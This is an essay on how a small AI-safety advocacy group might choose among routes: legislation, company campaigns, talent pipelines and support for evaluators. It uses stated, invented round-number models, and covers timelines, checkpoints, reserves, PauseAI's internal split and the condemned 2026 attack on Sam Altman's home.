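Every large movement attracts people who want to go further than the rest. Rogers says these people can help by drawing attention to an issue, or do harm by making the whole movement look bad. Her example of them helping is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactics, and the group itself said it had failed. Yet Social Change Lab credits the protests with greatly raising the issue's profile, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy.

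Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and some also read about a radical one. The radical group increased support for the moderate one through its tactics, not its more extreme aims. When the radical group destroyed property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more.

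The experiments measured support for a moderate group just after people read a description, not whether any company or government changed its behaviour. The effect also depended on readers seeing the two groups as separate. The public may not do so when an attacker turns out to have links to a peaceful organisation.

That happened in April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". OpenAI had earlier locked down its offices over a threat allegedly made by a senior member of another group, Stop AI. Both groups condemned violence then too.

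Violence endangers the people attacked and gives companies a reason to treat every critic as a security problem. Leicht has warned that a popular movement exposes "reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Organisers can't know what everyone in a chat room intends, but they can moderate it, ban threats, require a promise of nonviolence and decide beforehand who will call the police. The example group should do all of this before its first public event. It should also avoid telling frightened people that a few named executives are about to kill them and that nothing lawful can stop it.

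### Grassroots money and insider work

People who work in advocacy tend to think it needs more money. When BlueDot interviewed about 30 people in AI safety, mainly in the UK, in mid-2025, almost every organisation wanted more public-facing advocacy. Several thought a lack of public support was one of the main obstacles to good policy. Some interviewees were campaigners with an obvious interest in the answer, but others were policy researchers or worked at think tanks. The interviews took place before the new money and the incidents of 2026.

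The Climate Emergency Fund makes a similar claim about data centre groups, which it says run on almost no institutional money. They lack staff to keep people involved between hearings, lawyers for when developers sue, and anyone to train newcomers. This support is cheap compared with AI research. A grant of $10,000 might pay for a volunteer group's part-time organiser for several months, but would make no visible difference to a large evaluator.

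Even if grassroots groups are short of money, more of it might not do much good. Some funders may have looked at a protest of 300 people and concluded that more money wouldn't have drawn a bigger crowd. No one has measured how much an extra dollar for these groups changes a company's decisions, so the claim that they are the most underfunded part of the field is a judgement. A donor could still test it with a small grant tied to one local decision.

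More groups can also undermine each other. BlueDot's interviewees said that incompatible demands from different organisations sometimes made it easier for the UK government to do nothing. Some advised against mobilising the public behind narrow policies without thinking carefully about the consequences. That warning applies less to company campaigns, which need narrow demands, because a bad voluntary promise is much easier to correct than a bad law.

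The alternative is to work from inside companies and governments. Transformer credits insiders with persuading companies to set aside substantial computing power for safety research, and with building much of the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruited leading researchers to test models. Insiders also shaped the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but his successor cancelled the order, and they had no large public following to defend it. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US distrusts the whole approach and compares AI companies with oil companies that lied about climate change. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for when a company uses its safety staff to make faster development look respectable.

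People who already work at a developer have one great advantage when timelines are short, because they can object to a decision on the day it is made. A mass movement may take decades. The British campaign against the slave trade took twenty years, from 1787 to 1807, to get Parliament to ban the trade, though Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, finds hope in how quickly it changed public opinion.

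Rogers argues that movements benefit from having both kinds of group, provided they share an overall goal. An evaluator can then report its findings without joining protests, while protesters ask why the company redacted the report. The example group has no one inside an AI company, but it does have an insider in state politics, the staff member who knows the legislators. A rally that embarrassed one of them could do more harm than good, so the volunteers should tell her about every public action before they announce it.

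### A campaign the group could run

The group could begin with a large local customer instead of the AI company. A state university or a hospital chain may pay for thousands of AI accounts, and its head of computer security has good reason to want prompt notice of break-ins. Ten of the volunteers might work or study there. If the customer asked for the 72-hour promise when renewing its contract, the developer would have to answer a paying customer. The state pension fund may also own Anthropic shares now that the company is listed, and its managers could ask for the same promise as investors.

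Two staff members might each spend a fifth of their time on this for three months, which would cost the group about $10,000. They should first ask The Midas Project, which already tracks changes in companies' safety policies, whether the demand is worded well and whether anyone else is making it. If one customer agrees, the volunteers can take its letter to the next. If nobody has agreed after three months, the group will have spent little to find that out, and the security officers it met may still make good witnesses for the bill.

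## Comparing the routes for one group, with numbers

Three people can't run a course, manage an evaluator's accounts, work on a bill and run a company campaign all at once. To compare these routes, suppose the example group gives each route one staff-year (one employee's full time for a year), which costs about $100,000. The inputs below are invented round numbers, and evidence can replace some of them later.

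A staff-year of support for an existing organisation frees half a year of a specialist's time, whatever the horizon. That is 0.5 useful person-years.

A staff-year spent on a talent pipeline brings in n recruits, who start useful work after 1.5 years. Each recruit counts as q of a full worker, so the yield is q·n·max(0, T − 1.5).

A staff-year of advocacy raises a law's chance of passing by one percentage point, and the law takes effect 2.5 years after the work starts. Each staff-year therefore yields 0.01·max(0, T − 2.5) law-years, where a law-year is one year with the law in force.

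A staff-year of company campaigning adds one percentage point to the chance that a company makes a commitment after six months. The company keeps such commitments half the time, so the yield is 0.01 × 0.5 × max(0, T − 0.5) commitment-years. If a whole campaign has a 10% chance of success, the group's contribution is a tenth of that chance.

| Route | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 15 | Average, short weights | Average, wide weights |
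|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support (person-years) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pipeline (person-years) | 0 | 1.5 q·n | 3.5 q·n | 13.5 q·n | 1.925 q·n | 7.71 q·n |
| Advocacy, 2.5-year lag (law-years) | 0 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.01175 | 0.0684 |
| Advocacy, 1-year lag (law-years) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.023 | 0.0815 |
| Company campaign (commitment-years) | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.0225 | 0.0725 | 0.014 | 0.0433 |

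Each average multiplies the yield on a horizon by that horizon's weight and adds the results. For advocacy with the longer lag, the short weights give:

25% × 0 + 35% × 0.005 + 40% × 0.025 = 0.01175

Person-years and law-years are different units, so the routes can't be ranked by their averages. But dividing support's average of 0.5 by each of the other averages gives the point at which that route does as much good as support.

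| What the route needs to match support | Short weights | Wide weights | Wide weights, counting at most five years of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: value of q·n | 0.26 | 0.065 | 0.14 |
| Advocacy, 2.5-year lag: person-years per law-year | 43 | 7 | 16 |
| Advocacy, 1-year lag: person-years per law-year | 22 | 6 | 14 |
| Company campaign: person-years per commitment-year | 36 | 12 | 26 |

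With the short weights, the pipeline beats support if four staff-years of work bring in slightly more than one full-strength recruit who would otherwise have stayed away, which is a low bar. The bar for the law is higher, since each year in force must do as much good as 43 people working full time, about 4% of the field in 2025. A copy of California's law probably wouldn't meet it, but a law that led five developers to each hire nine more safety staff who did competent work would.

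The one percentage point is the weakest input, because nobody has measured how a staff-year of lobbying affects an AI bill. If the group adds only a tenth of a point, the law must be worth 430 person-years a year. The group also can't spend a full staff-year on lobbying, because its legal limit covers only about 60% of one job.

Thresholds are still more useful than a single score for each route, because people can agree on a comparison while disagreeing about absolute values. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. Their estimates for the 2027 timeline differed almost fivefold (0.21 and 0.044 on a scale where 1 is near the best possible), but both rated the future on the 2035 timeline higher. They warned, though, that doing the exercise on a different day could easily have changed which timeline came out ahead.

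### Replacing some of the guesses

The group's own course has a two-year lag, which leaves an average of 1.55 useful years on the short weights and raises the threshold for q·n to 0.32. At BlueDot's 19% counterfactual share, about 1.7 graduates per staff-year would have to go into safety work. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of participants in its extended programme were working full time on AI safety within five months. The course would need three students per staff-year at that rate, or seven at the 25% that BlueDot reports for its own courses. The 25% figure is a better guide for an evening course, since MATS had already selected its participants twice.

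A lag of 2.5 years is on the slow side for the law. The audits in Illinois start 20 months after the AI text appeared, and using that lag lowers the threshold on the short weights from 43 to 28. However, the 20-month figure comes only from a bill that passed at the first attempt.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) offers some evidence on whether companies keep their promises. It scored companies on the commitments they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six, including Anthropic and Google, all scored at least 60%.

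Replacing one half with 60% lowers the campaign's threshold from 36 to 30, and using 83% lowers it to 22. But the scores are an imperfect input for this calculation, because they depend on what companies disclose, many of the commitments were vague, and the government set up no way to monitor them. A company can also score well on a promise and drop it the following year. With the better inputs, the threshold is 28 for the law and between 22 and 30 for the commitment, so the evidence doesn't show which is lower.

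A law-year may also do more good than a commitment-year, because a law binds every large developer that operates in the state, while a commitment usually binds one. If it does twice as much good, advocacy is the better route on the short weights even with the original inputs.

The 0.5 for support may be too high. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that AI companies do as much safety work as their commercial interests justify. If outsiders do more of the same kind of work, the companies need to do less, and the total hardly changes. Advocacy can change the total because it alters what governments demand. The model is simplified and has no measurements behind it, but it describes a form of displacement that wouldn't show up in a funder's accounts. If this displacement halved the value of support, every threshold in the second table would halve too. The effect should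 be smaller for an evaluator running tests that companies would rather avoid than for one offering a service they would otherwise buy.

### How the horizon changes the order

On the short weights, the company commitment has a lower threshold than the law with the 2.5-year lag (36 against 43). On the wide weights they change places (12 against 7). The commitment starts two years sooner, but the calculation counts only half of each year. The law starts late and then counts in full. On a three-year horizon the commitment yields two and a half times as much as the law, and on a fifteen-year horizon the law yields 1.7 times as much as the commitment. They are equal at:

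T − 2.5 = 0.5 × (T − 0.5), which gives T = 4.5 years

A little doubt is enough to reverse the order. If the group moved just over 4% of its probability from the short weights to the fifteen-year horizon, the law would draw level. With a one-year lag, the law would be ahead on any horizon longer than 18 months. The choice may depend on when the legislature sits and when new laws take effect, which the group can look up.

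The fifteen-year figures overstate the value of every route except support. They assume that recruits stay for more than 13 years, a company keeps its promise for 14, and no other state would have passed the law in the meantime. If a fifth of recruits leave every five years, the work per recruit falls from 13.5 years to about 10, and the pipeline's threshold on the wide weights rises from 0.065 to 0.084.

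Actual losses could be larger. *More empirical data on value drift* counts people as dropping out only if they both leave the effective altruism community and stop working on anything it commonly considers high-impact. It also assumes that the movement continues in roughly its present form, but both the movement and the jobs it recommends may change over fifteen years.

A cruder correction is to count at most five years of benefit from anything, as in the last column of the second table. This roughly doubles the thresholds on the wide weights, but the law still ranks above the commitment.

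Leverage has the opposite effect. Under the earlier assumption of logarithmic returns, a person-year does more good on a short horizon, which favours support because support never misses the early years. On the short weights, q·n would then have to exceed 0.49, the law would have to be worth 86 person-years for each year in force, and the commitment would have to be worth 58. The pipeline could still pass with a good enough course, but the law would have to be much better than any the states have passed so far, or the group much better at lobbying than the assumed one point implies.

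Toby Ord would consider even the wide weights rather short. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and his median is 2038. A book takes about five years to have much effect, so on his odds it keeps 80% of its value. It would keep at most half on the example group's wide weights and nothing on the short weights. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

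His argument supports a few slow projects across the field, but it doesn't show that a three-person group should take one on. If the group really believes the short-timeline weights, his argument implies that it shouldn't.

### Skills and contacts

The calculation treats every staff-year as identical, but the group has one employee who knows the legislators and two who don't. Economists use *comparative advantage* to mean what someone gives up least to do, compared with other people, which can differ from what they do best. In an example from Greg Mankiw's economics textbook, quoted in the discussion of *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, the basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn faster than anyone else. He should still pay somebody to mow it, because in the two hours it takes him he could have earned $30,000 filming a commercial.

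Suppose the employee with the contacts is also the group's best organiser. In a year she could free 0.6 person-years for an evaluator, while a colleague could free 0.5. If she lobbied instead, she would add one percentage point to a law's chances, while the colleague would add a tenth of a point. If each year of the law is worth 60 person-years, her lobbying is worth about 0.7 person-years and her colleague's 0.07. Together they achieve about 1.2 person-years if she lobbies and the colleague does the evaluator's bookkeeping, but less than 0.7 if they swap jobs. The colleague should therefore go to the evaluator, even though she is better at both jobs.

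The comparison also depends on what people outside the group do. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* points out that in a community with shared values, somebody else will fill the most valuable positions anyway. It recommends asking how the whole community should spread its people across the open roles, then moving towards that allocation. If a national organisation is about to send an experienced lobbyist to the state, the group's lobbying becomes much less valuable, and the group loses much of its comparative advantage in lobbying.

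### Harm

All the yields so far are positive, but some of the work will do damage. If a staff-year of advocacy also adds a third of a point to the chance of a bad law that does equal harm each year, the net gain falls by a third and the threshold rises from 43 to 64.

Dickens thinks the risk of a weak law is tolerable. In a brief review of historical examples, he found that weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than the reverse, though both happened. He is more worried about what advocates say. He says that telling people AI is hugely important has encouraged some of them to build it, so he wants advocates to say that it is dangerous whoever builds it. This is good advice for the group's testimony, and following it takes no extra work.

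Among MATS alumni, safety jobs outnumber capabilities jobs eight to one. If one capabilities researcher does as much harm as one safety researcher does good, a pipeline with this ratio loses roughly an eighth of its benefit. The harm per person would have to be eight times larger to cancel the benefit entirely. The commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* who gave the ratio guesses that one new safety researcher makes up for about a hundred in capabilities, or perhaps only ten. If safety work does more to speed up AI than to make it safe, q is negative and no value of n makes the pipeline beneficial.

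Bergal's essay adds two harms that employment records would not show: misrepresenting the ideas to a wide audience and putting off people who might have been sympathetic. Support carries less of this risk because the evaluator handles public communication.

### Concentrating or splitting

If one route were clearly best and could use unlimited time, the group should put everything into it. A charity with three employees does not need a balanced portfolio, because the field has over a thousand workers and can supply the balance. Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that he favours a portfolio in which different people specialise in preparing for different dates. He thinks it is fine to choose a horizon, but a mistake to treat it as certain or to want everybody else to choose the same one.

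Splitting a small group across several routes leaves less time for the work itself, because each route has to be learned and set up. Suppose this takes a quarter of a staff-year per route, however many people then work on it. Setup would use a twelfth of the group's annual capacity if it pursued one route, and a third if it pursued all four.

But few opportunities have enough work for three people. An evaluator needs one bookkeeper, and a legislature may sit for only a few months. *Philanthropic diversification* makes the equivalent point about donors, who should sometimes split their giving because a small charity uses the first part of a very large gift better than the rest.

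Six months of referrals takes a tenth of a staff-year and, on the earlier assumptions, yields an average of 1.4 useful person-years with the short-timeline weights. The same staff time spent on support yields 0.05. Referrals would still yield more if they had only a 2% chance of putting an extra person into the field. The group couldn't repeat this ten times a year, because it would run out of suitable people it knows and vacancies it understands. So it should spend a tenth of a staff-year on referrals and the rest of its time on other work.

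Two routes can also raise each other's value. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives the example of events and marketing, each of which is worthless without the other. The routes here depend less on each other, but they share contacts. A hospital's head of computer security might ask an AI company for a promise in March, testify for a bill in April and recommend a colleague for a job at an evaluator in May. If the company campaign produces witnesses who add a quarter of a percentage point to the bill's chances, it has added as much as three months of lobbying would. A group that splits its effort should choose routes that share contacts in this way.

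Splitting, at least for a while, also lets the group run a small trial. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, recommends that large donors try many charity start-ups to learn which work best. A small group can do this only if the test is quick.

Suppose the example group thinks its pipeline is equally likely to have a q·n of 0.6 or 0.05. Without a trial, the average is 0.325, and a staff-year on the pipeline yields 0.63 person-years, slightly more than support would. Now suppose a five-week trial would reveal the true figure. The group would run the pipeline if it was 0.6 and switch to support if it was 0.05, and the same staff-year would yield about 0.72 person-years after subtracting the five weeks.

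If the trial gives the right answer only three times in four, the yield is 0.61, so the group would do better to skip it. The case for a trial is stronger if one person runs it and the result guides all three, because it takes the same amount of time but benefits more work. Five weeks is long enough to find out whether an employer will interview someone it hadn't considered, for example, but too short to find out whether that person is any good.

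This suggests that the example group should spend most of its time on two things. The employee with the contacts would work on one clause, and a colleague would support the evaluator, provided the evaluator can take on the help. The third employee could spend one day a week on referrals and the rest on whichever of the two has more work waiting. The course may well pass the threshold of 0.32, but it would come later, if at all, because it needs a large fixed effort before the first student arrives.

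The case for a course is much stronger if the fifteen-year horizon has a weight of 50%. Forethought lists outreach to students among the activities that gain most from longer timelines, and even with the five-year cap the pipeline would need a q·n of only 0.14. A group that used the wide weights could reasonably assign the third employee to the course full time and keep the other two in their current roles.

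### A group with strong ties to legislators

Now suppose the three employees are former legislative aides, one of whom used to run the office of the committee that handles technology bills. They know which member owes whom a favour, and roughly when a bill must move to survive. A staff-year of their work might add five points to a bill's chances, and the bill might take effect within a year. On the short weights, that gives:

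0.05 × 2.3 = 0.115 law-years

Each year of the law then needs to be worth only four or five person-years to match support. If the aides have overrated themselves fivefold, each year needs to be worth 22, which a useful law could still reach. The aides' contacts affect the result far more than the choice between the short and wide weights.

Some research supports the idea that such people are more effective. Dickens cites a 2009 book on American lobbying, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, which found that most factors didn't predict who won. One of the best predictors was how many former government policymakers a side employed as lobbyists. This doesn't prove that the former policymakers caused the victories, since a side that can afford them may have other advantages.

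The former aides should concentrate on advocacy. They should leave most of the drafting to lawyers who specialise in legislation, as Dickens suggests, and spend their time on conversations that only they can have. On short timelines, those conversations should be with the people who already control the legislative calendar, because a promising first-term member might take eight years to become committee chair.

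They can't all lobby full time, because the legal limit covers only about a fifth of three employees' hours. They could spend the rest on policy work that doesn't count towards the limit, and on placing other former aides in AI safety jobs. The company campaign is a poor fit because any volunteers could run it, and the aides might lose the access that makes their work valuable if they ran a clumsy campaign.

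### A group of experienced engineers

The answer changes again for three engineers who each have ten years' experience in computer security. They could run an evaluator's tests themselves instead of freeing someone else to do so. If they needed three months to learn the work and were fully competent after that, each engineer's first year would yield 0.75 useful person-years. Every other route would then have to achieve 50% more to compete. On the short weights, the law would need 64 person-years per year in force, the commitment would need 54, and the pipeline would need a q·n of 0.39. After the first year, each engineer's output would rise to a full person-year per year, and the thresholds would rise with it.

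If the equilibrium argument is even partly right, they will add less by joining a company team that does ordinary safety work than their skill suggests, because the company would have paid for that work anyway. Public testing bodies may need them more. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says that the American and British government AI institutes and the European AI Office must rely on outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. It made five grants in the first half of 2026, partly to help regulators test for the right risks and compare results between laboratories. An engineer who could start under an existing contract might be useful within weeks, whereas winning a new government contract could take up much of a one-year horizon.

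The engineers have little reason to found a course, but each should probably spend an hour a week supervising someone else's trainee. That takes about 3% of a working year, in which an engineer would otherwise produce roughly 0.02 person-years of testing. Supervision is worth as much if it creates just over a 1% chance of an extra full-strength researcher after 1.5 years, and the chance is probably higher because mentors are so scarce. The engineers could also offer to testify when a committee asks for witnesses, and leave the former aides to work out who will vote for the bill.

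## Setting checkpoints and deciding when to change course

A plan to "raise awareness among legislators" can't fail, because some legislator will always be slightly more aware by the end of the year. The example group should write its plan as dated predictions, such as "By 1 March, a senator from each party will have signed our clause", which will be plainly true or false on 2 March. PauseAI's organisers Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes admit in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), an appeal for funds, that PauseAI had no way of counting how many people took part in its campaigns until an email tool provided figures in 2026.

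### The critical path

A reader of PauseAI's theory of change suggested the critical path method, which NASA used for Apollo, and complained that the last stages relied on a single channel with no backup. To use the method, a planner lists every task, how long it takes and which tasks must come first. The longest chain of dependent tasks is the critical path, and a delay anywhere on it delays the finish. Other tasks have slack, the time they can slip without doing any harm:

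slack = latest possible start − earliest possible start

A group can find the latest possible start for each task by working backwards from the last date the work would be useful. Suppose the example group's legislature accepts new bills until 1 March 2027, and the group starts work eight weeks earlier, on 4 January. It needs two weeks to draft its clause on reporting break-ins by AI agents and four to find sponsors, and the legislature's lawyers need one to put the text in order. That leaves one week of slack. Finding a hospital witness takes three weeks, but the hearing isn't until 22 March, so that task has eight weeks of slack. If the group spends January phoning hospitals because they are easier to reach than senators, it may miss the deadline for the bill.

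Missing it could delay the start of the law by a year, from January 2028 to January 2029. On the short weights, the law's expected time in force before the planning horizon ends would then fall by about a third, from about 2.2 years to 1.5.

All seven weeks also depend on the employee who knows the legislators, so the plan needs a second path. Suppose the clause has a 50% chance of becoming law, and a state purchasing rule with the same reporting duty has a 30% chance of adoption. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

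1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65%

They aren't independent if the same employee handles both, because her illness or resignation could end both. She could introduce a colleague to the state's head of purchasing and leave the rest to him.

### A twelve-month plan

The group would review its work at the end of each quarter. The filing deadline needs a separate, earlier review, because one on 31 March would come too late. The thresholds are invented.

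| Date | Step | Measure | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | File the clause | Sponsors who have signed, one from each party | Stop work on the bill for this session and move the time to the purchasing rule |
| 31 March | Keep the evaluator's books | Of the last eight Fridays, at least four that its head of research spent on tests | Train a replacement and leave by 30 April |
| 30 June | Refer experienced people to employers | At least one interview from ten introductions | Stop referrals |
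| 30 June | Pass the bill | Votes won in both chambers | Keep the text ready and spend one day on it every few months |
| 30 September | Change state purchasing | At least one contract with the reporting duty | Stop unless a named official has promised a date |
| 31 December | Review the whole plan | Results that another organisation confirms it wouldn't have had otherwise | Discuss closing or merging |

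The group should agree on the last column before it starts, because after six months of work people usually find a reason to continue. A board member or a friend at another organisation could keep a copy and ask about it on each date.

A strict stopping rule will sometimes end good work. Suppose each introduction has a one-in-five chance of leading to an interview. Ten introductions would produce no interviews about 11% of the time, and six would produce none about 26% of the time. A group that expects a one-year horizon might still stop after six, because waiting for better evidence would use up more of its remaining time.

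Shevin and Johnson (2026), in *Funders Must Rethink How to Lead Through Tech-Inflected Uncertainty*, object to fixed targets altogether. They argue that social systems react unpredictably, so a target soon stops fitting, and that funders should hold goals "lightly" and pay more attention to relationships. They have a point about goals, since a senator might offer the group something better than the clause it was seeking, and it should accept. But a group that can revise its targets at any time can also explain away every failure. The group could allow changes between checkpoints, with the reason in writing, and forbid them once it knows it has missed a target.

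### Signals from outside

Some events should prompt a review before the next checkpoint.

| Signal | What would trigger a review | Route it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts shorten | The group now puts at least 50% on a one-year horizon | Support for existing organisations, and company demands that take effect within weeks |
| Forecasts lengthen | The group now puts at least 50% on fifteen years | Talent pipelines and slower legislation |
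| Major incident | Legislators start calling the group | Regulatory advocacy, if a text is ready |
| New federal law | It overrides or duplicates the clause | Company campaigns, and support for evaluators that can check compliance |
| Large new funder | It pays for something the group now provides | Talent pipelines, because people become scarcer relative to money |

An incident helps most when someone has prepared for it. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi writes that Representative Greg Casar had become worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that this laid the groundwork for his response to the Hugging Face attack. The example group could prepare for an incident now by giving three legislators a two-page briefing.

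A new rule might come from a body other than Congress. Hashim and Irwin report that the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body, used its first meeting to order a system for reporting AI incidents. If that system covers break-ins by AI agents, the group's clause will add much less.

Changing course has a downside too. In October, according to the 80,000 Hours archive, Wiblin advised AI company staff to check whether events had overtaken their projects and, if so, to move immediately. But an employee of the example group would lose about three months setting up a new route. With one useful year left, the new route would have to be at least a third better than the current one to make up for the lost time. With three months left, setup would use up about all the remaining time, so the employee should stay on the current route.

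### What a plan from January 2025 got right

In January 2025, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that recent events had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. It cited mainly shorter timelines, Donald Trump's return to the presidency, cheap and capable Chinese models, and new ways to improve AI by letting it compute for longer. The essay recommended work that could have an effect within a few years. It favoured public communication, mass movements, jobs inside AI companies and contacts in the Trump administration. It described European regulation, a strict national law and appeals to the American left as less promising.

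The essay's premise about timelines has held up well, since forecasts have shortened further. No strict national law has passed, and by November 2025 Transformer reported that the EU was set to weaken and delay its AI Act. The essay discussed state laws much less, and three have since passed.

Other premises of the essay also failed. It said that catastrophic risk had almost disappeared from mainstream discussion of AI. By November 2026, 56% of voters in one poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more named other issues, such as the cost of living, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*. The essay also said that warning shots (incidents that reveal a danger before it becomes catastrophic) would be somewhat less likely if companies kept their best models to themselves, but several occurred in the summer of 2026.

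The essay gave Democrats a 70% chance of winning the House in 2026 and a 20% chance of holding the Senate, and they won both. One result doesn't prove that 20% was too low. The essay also warned against alienating the left and described its advice as speculative and likely to change. But a group that had worked only with Republicans for those 22 months would now know very few committee chairs. Its work would still have some value, because a Republican president can veto bills.

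The Center for AI Safety says that the newly elected officials who favour a pause tend to be progressives, so a group could now easily make the opposite mistake and work only with them for the next two years. On the short weights, there is a 75% chance that the November 2028 presidential election will fall within the planning horizon. For each step in its plan, the example group should ask whether the work would still be useful if the other party won. The evaluator's accounts would still be useful, and so would a clause with a sponsor from each party, but a friendship with one governor's aide might not be.

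### How much money to keep

The example group spends $25,000 a month. A funder may take three months to decide on a grant, and an orderly closure might take another month, so the group needs a reserve of about $100,000. Saving much more than that is hard to justify on a short horizon. Money set aside for the fourth year is useful only if the horizon is longer than three years, which has a 40% chance on the short weights. To be worth saving, that money would have to do 2.5 times as much good per dollar as money spent now, or about 1.4 times as much on the wide weights.

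Spending the reserve on a single large effort in 2027 is also a mistake. Even on the short weights, the group's work has a 75% chance of still mattering after the first year. Ten years at the present rate would cost $3 million, which the group can't save. It could prepare for a long horizon by avoiding long leases and finding some recurring income. PauseAI's French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll, and da Rui and Fournes call it their first self-sustaining chapter.

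The group should also decide in advance what to cut. PauseAI has published plans for different levels of funding, starting at €200,000. The example group could apply for new money when it has six months of spending left, warn staff and volunteers at four months, and start closing at two. If it cut back to one employee with four months left, $100,000 would fund that person for a year.

Too much caution also has drawbacks. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that groups short of money develop a "scarcity mindset" and stop attempting ambitious work. Gates founded a grassroots group and is sympathetic to them, but the warning is plausible. The reserve is meant to be spent if a grant comes late.

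### PauseAI's split and its funding gap

PauseAI's global body and PauseAI US share a name and a cause but have separate leaders and staff. PauseAI let its national groups have their own websites, social media accounts and legal entities, which made it easier for them to act independently. In February 2026 the global website still listed Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, among its national leaders. By September, Astral Codex Ten reported that the two had recently "split acrimoniously".

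The global body describes PauseAI US as a distinct organisation with a different approach. When readers of the funding appeal asked for the full history, its staff called it delicate and left the answer to Fournes, the chief executive, who was on leave. One critic accused Elmore of personal attacks on him and others in AI safety on social media, and said he had asked both organisations to object. He wouldn't donate to PauseAI US while Elmore was associated with it, or to the global body while it kept the shared name and didn't say how closely the two had been linked at the start. Astral Codex Ten sided with the global body but still listed PauseAI US as an option for volunteers.

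PauseAI US's staff defended Elmore's posts, saying that people who join AI companies mostly hear praise and that someone should tell them the work is wrong. They also said their top priority was arranging for volunteers to meet congressional offices. One reader went through Elmore's posts and thought her role was probably useful. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore says she spent a great deal of time answering demanding questions for a donation vote among effective altruists. She ranked well and some readers gave separately, but she received none of the prize money. She no longer thought it worth trying to persuade effective altruists.

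These exchanges are mostly about tone and how to treat people who work with AI companies. They don't settle what finally separated the two bodies or who was more at fault.

The confusion has hurt both of them. In *Best way to start a local group*, a volunteer describes applying to start a chapter of PauseAI US, thinking it was part of PauseAI. After more than a month without an answer, the volunteer felt that most of their energy was going to waste and set up a coffee meeting instead. The press doesn't always distinguish the two either. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported on the questions facing "Pause AI" after the attack on Altman's home and carried a photograph of Elmore.

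The global body now licenses its name to chapters, can revoke the licence, and asks every member to sign a code of conduct. These terms are much easier to agree on before a chapter has its own donors. If the example group lets volunteers in another city use its name, it should set out on one page who owns the name, the website and the mailing list, and what happens if the two groups separate.

The global body was also short of money. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote in an appeal that it had run on less than $600,000 since 2023 and had enough to last until October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive, the same as the example group's whole budget. *One year of PauseAI UK* reported that the global body could fund the British chapter only until the end of June, with nothing secured after that. One reader of the appeal asked whether chapter organisers knew that the central staff they relied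 on might be gone within months. If the example group faces a similar shortage, it should tell its volunteers before they hear about it elsewhere.

### Tired staff and expired dates

Rodriguez says she would like to spend 2027 working normal hours but couldn't live with herself if it turned out to be the last year that mattered. That is understandable, but long hours may not produce more work. Someone who works 50% more than usual for eight months and then needs four months off has done one normal year's work, and colleagues have had to cover the absence.

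Volunteers can wear out sooner. One member of PauseAI's Australian chapter spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician, then left the first meeting confused and demoralised. The chapter now shares sample emails and offers to send an experienced volunteer along. Similar support would take the example group a few hours a month.

A stated date can do lasting damage to a group's credibility. Rodriguez says the world could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months (by May 2028 at the latest), and adds that there may be more time. A volunteer who repeats this to a senator may well leave out the "could". If the senator is still in office in 2029 and life looks normal, the group will have trouble getting another meeting.

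The group's short weights put the chance that only a year is left at one in four, so it should tell people that chance rather than say that only a year is left. It should also explain why the bill is worth passing even if AI takes another ten years. If the group does state a date and that date passes, it should be the first to point this out.

### When to close, merge or hand over

The Center for AI Policy closed because its money ran out. A group that decides to close while it still has money can choose what happens to its work. The example group should close if it misses most of its targets at two checkpoints in a row and the organisations it helps say they would hardly notice if it were gone. It should also consider closing if the employee with the contacts leaves and nobody can replace her, since the clause depends on her.

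A merger makes sense when another group does similar work, wants the staff and agrees on strategy. Because negotiations take months, the group would have to start them while it still had most of its reserve. If it had only two months of money left, it would do better to close, give its draft clause and contact notes to an organisation that will use them, and pay its staff properly for their last weeks. US law requires a charity that closes to distribute its remaining assets for charitable purposes.

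Volunteers can move much faster than an organisation can, and the group might pass them to a larger group even if it stays open, for example if the bill fails in June and the next session is months away. But a link to the larger group's sign-up page may not be enough. About 200 people a month apply to volunteer with PauseAI's global federation, faster than it can take them in. The example group should first find a specific organiser who has work for ten people that month, then ask which of its volunteers want to go and introduce them to the organiser in person.
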